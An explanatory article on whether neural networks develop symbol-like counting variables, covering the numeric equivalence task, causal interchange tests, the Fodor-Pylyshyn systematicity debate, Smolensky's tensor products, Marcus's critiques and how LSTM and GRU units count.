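# Symbol-like number variables in neural networks and the debate over connectionist symbol processing

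## What is a number variable, and what task is used to look for one?

A symbol-like number variable is a quantity inside an artificial neural network that works much like a counter in an ordinary computer program. The main study of such variables is *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), by Grant, Goodman and McClelland, who trained small networks to produce as many items as they had just received, then looked inside the networks for a variable that tracked the count. Since the 1980s, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether networks of this kind ("connectionist" systems, in older terminology) can represent symbols at all, and a counter is a very simple test case.

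A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total, and sends the output to other units. Programmers design this arrangement, but training sets the weights. During training, the network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right one, and an automatic procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these shifts, the network may do its task without a mistake, but its programmers may still not know what procedure it follows.

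The examples here are sequences of tokens, each drawn from a short fixed list, and the network is trained by next-token prediction. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that did come next, the loss for that step is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. This loss is the only training signal, so training provides no description of what the sequences are about.

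### What a network carries between steps

Good predictions usually depend on tokens that arrived some time ago, and network designs differ in how they keep hold of them. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) of fixed length that it updates at each step:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token, $h_t$ is the hidden state before that token arrives, $f$ is the learned update, and $g$ is a small additional network that turns the new state into a prediction $\hat{x}_{t+1}$. Earlier tokens can affect later predictions only through $h$. Grant and colleagues used two recurrent designs, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The difference that matters here is that a GRU carries one vector from step to step and an LSTM carries two. Most networks in the study had vectors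 of 128 numbers, and a few had 20.

A transformer, the design behind current large language models, has no such bottleneck. It computes each prediction from the whole history of tokens, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. In practice it stores some intermediate results for every past token to avoid recomputing them, so its memory grows with the sequence. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that a GRU carried 32 numbers, or 128 bytes, however long the episode lasted, while a transformer's stored history took up 8.2 kilobytes at step 33 and 262 kilobytes at step 1,024. *Key-Value Means* (2026) points out that a fixed-size state has to represent more and more information with the same capacity. This is a reason to expect a counter in a recurrent network in particular. If all that matters about the last fifteen tokens is how many there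 were, a recurrent network can store that one number instead of fifteen records, whereas a transformer can go back to the tokens.

If a hidden state holds a count, there probably won't be a single unit that stands for it, because networks tend to develop distributed representations. In *Symbols Among the Neurons*, Touretzky and Hinton (1985) defined these as representations in which activity in many units represents each symbol and each unit helps represent many symbols. A local code, by contrast, has one unit per symbol. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit Hinton with showing in 1986 that networks can learn distributed codes by themselves. They also describe how Elman, in 1991, followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it worked through sentences word by word. Researchers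 have therefore looked for structure in hidden states for nearly as long as the networks have existed, but the standard of proof has changed.

### What makes something a variable

Grant and colleagues describe the variables in a program as "distinct, typed, mutable entities" that can take many values and are processed by well-defined functions. *Distinct* means a program can change one variable without changing the others. *Typed* means a variable holds values of one kind, such as whole numbers. *Mutable* means its value can change while the program runs.

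The part about functions is more important than it may seem. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives the example of a shop's program that computes a bill as `total_cost = item_cost * number_ordered`. The instruction doesn't specify a particular price or quantity, and it works just as well for an order of a size that no customer has ever placed. Marcus contrasts this with a table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel. The table also gives correct answers, but it can't be used to work out a fifth entry because it contains four separate facts and no rule.

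Marcus also describes how a physical system might hold a variable. It could use one bucket whose level is the value, or several buckets, such as four that hold the quarters, dimes, nickels and pennies making up an amount of change. A variable can thus be spread over several physical parts, provided the same operation applies to every part. Distributed representation goes further, because a unit in a network may serve several variables at once, while each of Marcus's buckets serves only one.

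A natural first way to test whether a network has a variable in this sense is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activity as input and guesses the quantity of interest. Accurate guesses show that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found an unusually clear case of the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image patch by patch through a series of layers, to report how many objects a picture contained, from one to ten. It answered every test image correctly. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a patch containing an object with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Huang and Chang then recorded the activity at such a patch while the network processed a picture of two objects,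 and copied it into the same place while the network processed a picture of one. In the final layers, this left the answer at "one". In the middle layers, where the probe read the total poorly, it changed the answer to "two". The evidence comes from a single trained network and 20 pairs of images, and their explanation is tentative. Still, one such case is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the count in every place where a probe can read it.

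This also happens outside image models. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes recovered many task variables from the network's activity, but deleting the directions the probes relied on showed that those directions had no special causal role in its computation.

Grant and colleagues met the same problem in one of their own counting networks, an LSTM with vectors of 20 numbers. Two of its units, 12 and 18, rose and fell so closely with the count that someone reading the activity plots would probably call them the counter. But when the researchers copied the values of both units from one run into another, the network's later behaviour matched what a transferred count would produce in only 39.9 per cent of trials, and its mistakes followed no regular pattern, such as being off by one. The two units may well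 carry part of the count, but they plainly don't carry all of it.

For these reasons, the working definition of a neural variable is causal. A neural variable is a subspace of a network's activity whose contents an experimenter can exchange between runs with the same effect as exchanging a program variable. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible hidden states. The position along one such direction is a weighted sum of the activities of many units, so the definition allows for distributed codes. It also covers most of what "variable" usually means. If the exchange changes the count and leaves everything else intact, the count is distinct. If the network then continues correctly whichever value it receives, its later processing treats the different values by what amounts to a common rule. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right directions from examples of such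 exchanges.

### The numeric equivalence task

Looking for a number variable requires a task that depends on quantity and yet never hands the network a number. In the numeric equivalence task, a complete sequence looks like this:

`BOS D D D T R R R EOS`

BOS marks the beginning of the sequence and EOS marks the end. The three D's are demonstration tokens, T is a trigger that ends the demonstration, and the R's are response tokens. The network has to produce one R for every D and then EOS. No token means "three" and no label gives the quantity, so a network that succeeds has had to extract it from the structure of the sequences.

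Grant and colleagues adapted the task from Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004). Gordon asked speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language, to lay out as many batteries as there were objects in front of them. Frank and colleagues (2008) later found that Pirahã has no word for any exact quantity. The largest quantity in Grant and colleagues' version, 20, matches the human experiments in Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi's *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (2022).

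The quantity for each sequence is drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 20. During the demonstration, the network cannot fully predict the next token, because nothing in the sequence indicates when the trigger will arrive. After the trigger every token is fixed, and Grant and colleagues measure accuracy on this part of the sequence. They count a trial as correct only if the network predicts every response token and the final EOS. In each condition they trained five networks from different random starting weights, and they analysed only networks that reached at least 99 per cent accuracy.

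Sequences with quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 never appear in training. These gaps are spread fairly evenly over the range, include both odd and even numbers, and leave three trained quantities at each end (1, 2 and 3; 18, 19 and 20). Success on the missing quantities counts against the idea that the network has memorised a response for each quantity, as in Marcus's table of names. But the test is milder than it looks, because the network already meets a count of four when it trains on longer sequences. A sequence with five D's passes through a point at which exactly four have arrived, and later through a point at which four responses remain, so only the arrival of the trigger at four is new. Every missing quantity also has trained neighbours on both sides, so the test does not cover the open-ended generalisation that Marcus has in mind, to quantities such as 21 or 200.

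The task has three main versions, which differ only in their tokens. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token, with one chosen at random for each position, so a sequence of quantity two might be `BOS D3 D1 T R R EOS`. The Single-Object version has one kind, as in the example with three D's above. The Same-Object version uses a single token, C, for both demonstration and response, so a sequence of quantity two is `BOS C C T C C EOS`.

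Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count*, an earlier paper from the same group, explain why the tokens matter. A network can in principle solve the Same-Object version, which they called the Copy Task, by repeating the demonstration literally, with no notion of quantity. With three kinds of D and a separate R, literal copying fails, and memorising whole sequences becomes harder. In the Single-Object version each quantity has one sequence, so the training set contains only 16 different sequences, whereas ten demonstration tokens of three kinds can come in 59,049 orders. Memorising is still possible, because a network that learned to ignore the differences among the three kinds would be back with 16 cases. In the Same-Object version, if the network keeps a single count, the same token C must raise it before the trigger and lower it afterwards.

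Each version also has a Variable-Length form, which Grant and colleagues used for some of the transformers. It scatters "void" tokens, which the network must not count, through the demonstration, as in `BOS V D V V D T R R EOS`, so the network can't work out the quantity from the position of the trigger.

### Two programs that solve the task

Programs can solve this task using different counts, so a claim that a network contains "a count" has to specify which one. Grant and colleagues compare their recurrent networks mainly with two programs. The Up-Down program has a variable called Count, which goes up by one with each demonstration token and down by one with each response token. The Up-Up program has two variables, Demo Count and Resp Count, which only go up. Both programs also have a Phase variable, which is 0 during the demonstration and 1 afterwards. When Phase is 1, the Up-Down program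 ends the sequence if Count is 0, and the Up-Up program ends it if its two counts are equal.

The table shows how both programs process the sequence with three D's. Each row gives the values stored after the program processes the token on the left, and the token it then outputs.

| Token received | Phase (both) | Count (Up-Down) | Demo Count (Up-Up) | Resp Count (Up-Up) | Output (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
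| BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | D |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | D |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | D |
| T | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | R |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | R |
| R | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | R |
| R | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | EOS |

During the demonstration, both programs predict another D, and the sequence supplies the trigger. The trigger changes Phase but not the counts. The last column is the same for both programs at every step, whatever the quantity.

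The Up-Up program stores more information than the Up-Down program. Count always equals Demo Count minus Resp Count, so it can be calculated from the two values the Up-Up program stores, but those values can't be recovered from Count alone. For example, Count is 1 both after three D's and two R's and after seven D's and six R's, so the Up-Down program is in the same state in both cases. The Up-Up program stores 3 and 2 in the first case and 7 and 6 in the second.

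An experimenter can reveal this difference by overwriting a variable. After both programs have processed the first R in the table, each is due to produce two more. If the experimenter then replaces Count in the Up-Down program with its value from the run with seven D's and six R's, Count becomes 1, and the program produces one more R and stops. If the experimenter instead replaces Demo Count in the Up-Up program with its value from that same run, Demo Count becomes 7 while Resp Count stays at 1, so the program produces six more R's. Differences that no such replacement could reveal do not matter here. A version of the Up-Down program that also added 1 to Count and then subtracted it at every step would be written differently, but Grant and colleagues treat it as the same program.

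## Why did critics doubt that neural networks could represent symbols?

The doubts grew out of a theory about what symbols do, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1976. They argued that general intelligence requires a "physical symbol system", and that a large enough one could achieve it. Newell developed the idea in *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980). Such a system stores expressions, which are symbols in some physical arrangement, and runs processes that create, copy, change and erase them. A symbol designates a thing if a process given the symbol can behave in a way that depends on the thing. `Count` in the Up-Down program is a symbol in this sense, because the instruction to add 1 to it changes whatever number the program currently stores under that name.

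In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned the past tense of English verbs, apparently without using symbols. (McClelland later worked with Grant and Goodman on the counting networks.) Linguists usually explained the past tense with a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb stem and a memorised list of exceptions such as *came*. The network had neither, and used a single set of weights to turn a code for the sound of the stem into a code for the sound of the past tense, for regular and irregular verbs alike. Partway through training, it began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, as young children do when they start to say *goed*.

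The network coded a word as a set of sounds, each with its two neighbours. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives the example of *weed*, which becomes a *w* between the start of the word and *ee*, an *ee* between *w* and *d*, and a *d* between *ee* and the end of the word. This scheme suits the past tense because the pronunciation of the regular ending depends on the last sound of the stem (compare *weeded*, *buzzed* and *bussed*). But a row of three identical sounds produces the same set as a row of four, so a network that received its input in this form could not tell them apart.

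Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the childlike errors came from the training schedule, which jumped from ten verbs, mostly irregular, to several hundred, mostly regular. They also noted that the network produced strange past-tense forms for some unfamiliar verbs, such as *membled* for *mailed*. A rule with a variable for the stem can't make this kind of error, because it copies the stem whatever it sounds like.

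Connectionists disagreed about what their networks showed. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, described an "eliminative" connectionism that rejected symbol manipulation as a way to describe the mind. Other researchers, including Touretzky and Hinton, were building networks that manipulated symbols. Connectionism's most influential critics argued that these were the only two options and that neither gave connectionists what they wanted.

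### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this criticism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They accepted that networks represent things but asked whether those representations have parts, and they compared two simple machines. A "classical" machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The expression "A&B" physically contains "A", and the machine's operation depends on that fact. In a network, one node might stand for A&B and excite another that stands for A. The "A" in the label "A&B" is not part of the node, and relabelling the nodes would not change how the network runs.

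Their main argument has five premises:

1. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Constituents explain it. The two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Nodes in a network have causal connections but no constituents, so a network that can represent one of the thoughts need not be able to represent the other.
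5. A network could have constituents, and processes that respond to their arrangement, by implementing a classical system. But then the classical theory would explain thought, and the network would only describe the machinery underneath.

It follows that a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to the classical theory.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They made the same point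 about reasoning. Nobody can infer P from "P and Q" and from "P and Q and R and S" but not from "P and Q and R", although it would be easy to build a network with just that gap. They called a mind with such arbitrary gaps "punctate". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two common replies, that people are less systematic than this and that specialised networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed.

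An older argument for classical symbols started from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted it, but they preferred an argument that didn't require connectionists to believe in unlimited abilities. In discussing productivity, they also noted that a computer can receive more memory and keep the same program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections, which are its program. A network of fixed size therefore cannot extend its counting range simply by adding storage, as a person can with pencil and paper.

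Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the fourth premise applies even to distributed representations, which have parts. In their view, a part is a constituent only if it has its own meaning and contributes that meaning to the whole. A pattern of activity over a hundred units could stand for a thought without any part of the pattern standing for part of the thought. Having each unit stand for a feature is not enough either. Suppose the thought "John loves Mary" is the set of features *John-as-subject*, *loves* and *Mary-as-object*. Combining it with "Bill hates Sally" gives a set of six features, and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" gives the same six. More specific features, such as *John-as-lover-of-Mary*, would distinguish the two thoughts, but then the network would need almost as many features as there are sentences.

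As for the fifth premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as theories of implementation, but they thought such theories were no more useful to psychologists studying thinking than biochemistry is. This may be fair when an engineer wires a network to behave like a symbol-processing machine. It is less obviously fair when a network develops the same organisation through training, because the network's learning then explains where the symbols came from, whereas a classical theory takes them as given.

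### Smolensky's reply: below the symbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected both options. In a classical model, he wrote, a symbol both refers to something and is the thing that the model's operations manipulate. Smolensky assigned these two roles to different levels. The operations in a network are arithmetic on the activities of single units, which he called subsymbols, and each subsymbol stands for a feature finer than any everyday concept. A concept such as *coffee* corresponds to a pattern over many subsymbols. Psychologists can still describe the network in terms of concepts and rules, but only approximately. The network satisfies many "soft" numerical constraints at once, which often looks like following a hard rule, but its behavior sometimes departs from that rule.

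In this account, a concept's code varies with its context. Removing what the pattern for "can with coffee" shares with "can without coffee" leaves a different remainder than the same procedure does for "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would undermine reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. They argued that similar relations aren't enough unless someone can say what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion, which nobody had done.

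Smolensky acknowledged that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought. But he didn't want networks that merely implemented symbolic programs, because he expected them to be as brittle as the programs themselves. He used the tensor product to give distributed patterns constituents.

### Tensor products

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string *aba*, the roles are first, second and third position, and the fillers are *a*, *b* and *a*. Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role has a vector $r$. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every number in $f$ by every number in $r$. The resulting grid of products is the tensor product $f \otimes r$. The code for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

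$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take the two names in "John saw Mary", leaving out the verb. Let John be $(2, 1)$ and Mary $(1, 3)$, and let the subject role be $(1, 0)$ and the object role $(1, 1)$. Then

$$\text{John} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{Mary} \otimes \text{object} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

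Four units with activities 3, 1, 4 and 3 therefore hold the whole structure. For "Mary saw John", the same calculation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences have different codes, even though they use the same two names and the same two roles. Without roles they would have the same code, because John plus Mary is $(3, 4)$ in either order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty, called the "binding problem", through several decades of cognitive science.

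The sum would be of little use if the network couldn't recover what went into it. Smolensky showed that it can, through a step that he called unbinding. For each role $r_i$ there is an unbinding vector $u_i$ whose product with $r_i$ is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. (The product of two vectors here is their dot product: multiply matching entries and add the results.) Multiplying the code by $u_i$ removes every other binding:

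$$s\,u_i = \sum_j f_j\,(r_j \cdot u_i) = f_i$$

In the example, the unbinding vector for the subject role is $(1, -1)$. Its product with $(1, 0)$ is 1 and with $(1, 1)$ is 0. Applying it to the code for "John saw Mary" subtracts the right-hand column from the left, which gives $(3 - 1,\ 4 - 3) = (2, 1)$, the vector for John. The unbinding vector for the object role, $(0, 1)$, selects the right-hand column, $(1, 3)$, which is the vector for Mary.

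Unbinding is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. At most $n$ role vectors of length $n can be linearly independent, which limits how many roles can be unbound exactly. A cruder method skips computing $u_i$ and multiplies the code by the role vector itself. This gives the right answer, apart from a change of scale, when the roles are at right angles to one another. The roles in the example aren't, so multiplying by the subject role $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 4)$, an equal mixture of John and Mary. As a structure outgrows the network, answers become more mixed, but there is no sharp point at which storage fails.

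Smolensky also showed that most earlier schemes for coding structures in networks were special cases of tensor products. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every role gets its own bank of units, like a register in a computer. Rumelhart and McClelland's code for verbs was a tensor product with each sound as a filler and its pair of neighbours as the role. In the general case, every unit can take part in every binding, so a variable can exist without its own bank of units.

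### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990. By their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is "tokened", meaning that an instance of it is physically present, whenever the second is. When someone writes "John saw Mary", the word "John" is on the page. But the network above contains only the activities 3, 1, 4 and 3. No unit or group of units contains John's $(2, 1)$, and the same four numbers can be broken into a sum in countless other ways. Only the activities that are physically present affect the next units. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents in a tensor product are not really there and so cannot cause anything, whereas the constituents in a classical machine affect what happens.

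They also objected that a network with tensor products can be systematic but doesn't have to be. A designer could just as well build one that binds John to the subject role but never to the object role. In their view, a theory needs to explain why minds are always systematic, and one that merely permits systematicity doesn't do that.

The first objection has a good answer. If a later unit receives the two activities in the top row of the grid with weights 1 and −1, their weighted sum is the first number in the subject's vector, whoever the object is. That unit responds to the subject, and replacing John with another subject changes its response to match the new vector. The four numbers can be decomposed mathematically in many ways, but the network's later weights are sensitive to only some of them. Tim van Gelder made the related argument in 1990 that a system can reliably put constituents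 together and take them apart without keeping each one physically intact inside the whole. Experiments are then needed to determine whether a particular network treats a component as a constituent.

The second objection is harder to answer, but classical systems face it too. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that someone could write a symbolic grammar in which *a* may appear only in the first position of a relation and *b* and *c* only in the others. This grammar would have constituents but would not be systematic. They reply that it would be more complicated than the ordinary grammar, so a symbolic system is systematic "by default" and a network is not. They note that Smolensky agreed that systematicity comes almost automatically with symbols but takes ingenuity to get from a network. The argument about defaults is weaker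 than Fodor and Pylyshyn's original claim, because it concerns which design is simpler rather than which is possible, and it leaves open what training will produce.

Neither side persuaded the other. Smolensky later argued that the classical trees encoded in a network's vectors explain its behaviour even though they don't cause it. Fodor rejected that argument too, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

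### From a special issue to "Dead or Alive?"

Smolensky's tensor paper appeared in "Connectionist Symbol Processing", a 1990 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that Hinton edited. The issue included several ways of storing structures in networks. Touretzky's BoltzCONS system built and modified linked lists, a basic data structure in the Lisp programming language. Jordan Pollack trained a network to compress the vectors for two branches of a tree into one vector of the same length and then recover them. By repeating this compression, the network could store a whole tree in a single vector. Pollack's network learned its codes from examples, whereas in the basic tensor product method the designer chooses the roles and vectors.

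Researchers built more models but disagreed about what they proved. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists work by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others that had been proposed as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and adds that it was generally unclear whether the models did answer them. In August 1998 Touretzky asked a mailing list of connectionist researchers whether connectionist symbol processing was dead. The replies became a joint article in 1999, "Connectionist Symbol Processing: Dead or Alive?", edited by Arun Jagota, Tony Plate, Lokendra Shastri and Ron Sun. Its contributors described many active lines of work, but after a decade researchers still had no agreed test for whether a model had succeeded.

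### Marcus and the odd numbers

Gary Marcus offered something close to a test in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He considered the identity function, whose output is always the same as its input. A network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a binary number, and it trains only on even numbers, such as 0010, 0100 and 1010. It learns these perfectly and also handles even numbers it hasn't seen. When given 1111, however, it answers 1110, while people who have seen the same examples answer 1111.

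The reason lies in how networks learn. In the simplest version of the training procedure, the change to the weight between input unit $j$ and output unit $i$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - y_i)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input unit's activity, $y_i$ is the output unit's activity, $t_i$ is the correct output, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit always has $x_j = 0$ during training and its weights never change. The last output unit, meanwhile, learns to stay off, because 0 is always its correct output. The other output units have learned to copy their own digits, but the formula for the last unit contains nothing about them, so it can't benefit from what they have learned. Marcus called this "training independence". He found the same failure in networks with hidden units between input and output, where the last output unit still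 only ever has 0 as its target.

The network hasn't made a mistake, since "copy the first three digits and then write 0" fits all the training examples just as well as "copy the number". But Marcus was asking which generalisation people make, and they treat the number as a single thing to copy. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to invented sentences such as *ga ti ga*. They then paid more attention to *wo fe fe* than to *wo fe wo*, although every syllable was new to them. Several groups responded with networks that reproduced this result, but Marcus argued that some of them had built-in variables.

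Marcus also recognised that the failure depends on how the network codes its numbers. If a single unit's activity represents the number, say 0.6 for six and 0.7 for seven, then one connection with a weight of 1 copies every number, odd or even, whether or not it appeared in training. He therefore argued against networks that do without variables but accepted networks that implement them. A quantity that varies smoothly along one direction in a hidden state would resemble his single unit much more than his row of digits.

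### Four tests for a counter

The dispute was mostly about language and thought, but the arguments also imply tests that experimenters can apply to something as small as a counter.

A counter should represent a given number the same way in every context, just as "slower than" keeps the same meaning throughout the inference about turtles. In the Multi-Object task, three demonstration tokens can be D1 D1 D1 or D3 D1 D2, and a program's Count variable is 3 either way. A network with a separate pattern of activity for every such sequence would resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book.

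A counter's values should also be interchangeable, just as John and Mary can swap places as the subject and object of a sentence. If a network can hold a count of 3 in the demonstration phase and 7 in the response phase, it should also be able to hold 7 in the first and 3 in the second, and continue correctly from either. Swaps might instead work well between nearby numbers and badly between distant ones, which would fit the "graded state machines" that Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland described in 1991.

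Answering Fodor and McLaughlin's objection requires evidence that a component has a causal role. In the tensor example, an experimenter could subtract John ⊗ subject from the code for "John saw Mary" and add Mary ⊗ subject, which changes the four activities from 3, 1, 4 and 3 to 2, 1, 6 and 3, the code for "Mary saw Mary". If the rest of the network then behaves as though Mary were the subject, the component has a causal role, even though no single unit holds it. An experimenter can test a neural variable in the same way by exchanging a count between runs.

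Finally, Marcus's odd-number example requires rules that extend to new values. A network that has learned to add 1 from quantities up to 20 should be able to reach 21. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because a hidden state of fixed size can hold numbers only with limited precision, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves distinguished what a system knows from the memory it has available. A network that produced 20 or 22 responses to 21 demonstration tokens might be applying the right rule imprecisely, but one that produced three would look much more like the network that turned 1111 into 1110.

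## How can a recurrent network count?

In Marcus's example, a single unit copies any number it receives as input. A network that counts has to produce the number itself by counting up one token at a time, then count back down, using the same update rule at every step. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied this problem mainly with strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, written $a^n b^n$. Apart from its trigger, the Single-Object task has the same structure, with D in place of *a* and R in place of *b*.

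Computer scientists call a set of strings like this a language. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can't recognise $a^n b^n$ for every $n$, because it would need a different state for each number of *a*'s. A machine with a single counter can recognise the whole language. If $n$ has an upper limit, though, a finite automaton is enough. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that 22 states cover every $n$ up to 10. By the same reckoning, 42 states cover every $n$ up to 20, the largest quantity in the numeric equivalence task. A network that counts correctly within its trained range may therefore be unable to count without limit.

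### Adding and subtracting 1

An LSTM comes closest to an ordinary counter. One of the two vectors it carries is the cell state $c$, and each unit of it changes as follows:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value the unit keeps, and the input gate $i$ sets how much of a candidate value $\tilde{c}$ it adds. The output gate $o$ controls what the unit passes on to the rest of the network. All three gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. The network computes them afresh at each step from the current token and the previous $h$. The forget gate, for instance, is

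$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$

where $W^f$, $U^f$ and $b^f$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) shows how to turn one such unit into a counter. The forget gate stays at 1. The input gate is 1 for every D and R, and the candidate is +1 for D and −1 for R. The update is then $c_t = c_{t-1} + 1$ in the demonstration and $c_t = c_{t-1} - 1$ in the response. At the trigger, the input gate is 0, so the count does not change. The unit then has the same value as Count in the Up-Down program at every step.

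The rest of the network receives this count only through $\tanh(c)$. Since $\tanh(0)$ is 0 and $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, later units can easily distinguish a count of 0 from any other. But $\tanh(19)$ and $\tanh(20)$ are both almost exactly 1, so large counts are nearly indistinguishable outside the cell. The tanh output is good enough for the Up-Down program, which only checks whether Count is 0. The Up-Up program has to compare two counts, and Weiss and colleagues point out that an LSTM can't do this reliably through the tanh.

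A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, but it gets very close for large inputs. An input of 5 gives 0.993, and an input of 10 gives 0.99995. Researchers call a gate "saturated" when it is so near 0 or 1 that the difference no longer matters. Without saturation, the counter leaks. If the forget gate is 0.99 and everything else is perfect, the unit reaches only 18.2 after 20 D's. It keeps losing 1 per cent at each step as it counts down, so it reaches 0 on the 17th R instead of the 20th. With ten D's or fewer it still reaches 0 on the right step, so a leaky counter can pass every test on short sequences.

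### Counting in a bounded space

A GRU has no separate cell state, and each unit of its hidden state is a weighted average:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

The update gate $z$ is the share of the old value that the unit replaces. (Weiss and colleagues use $z$ for the share it keeps, which swaps the two terms.) A second gate, $r$, controls how much each old value contributes to the candidate $\tilde{h}$, and $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, which lies between −1 and 1. A state that starts at 0 therefore stays in that range, so it can't keep counting up or down in equal steps indefinitely.

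A small calculation illustrates the difficulty, though it does not describe a mechanism that anyone has found in a trained network. Take one GRU unit that starts at 0, with an update gate fixed at 0.05 and a candidate of 1 for every D. After $n$ D's its value is

$$h_n = 1 - 0.95^n$$

The first step is 0.05, and each later step is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. The 20th step is about 0.019 and brings the unit to 0.64. If the candidate is −1 for every R, the first step down is 0.082, because the unit is now much further from its target. The unit gets back to 0 in about 10 steps, compared with the 20 it took to rise.

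A smaller gate makes the steps more even. With a gate of 0.001, the unit would return to 0 on the right step from every quantity up to 20, but neighbouring counts would differ by only about 0.001, and later units would have to detect that difference. The steps up always shrink with a constant gate, so a single unit with constant gates can match quantities only over a limited range, and even a short range requires very fine steps.

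A gate that depends on the state could keep the steps equal. For steps of 0.04, the update gate would have to rise from 0.04 on the first D to 0.167 on the 20th, then drop to 0.022 on the first R and rise again to 0.038 on the last. The network could do this in principle, but it would have to set the gate to a precise intermediate value every time, whereas an LSTM only has to push its gates to their limits. Weiss and colleagues expected this need for precision to make a GRU's counting harder to learn and less stable.

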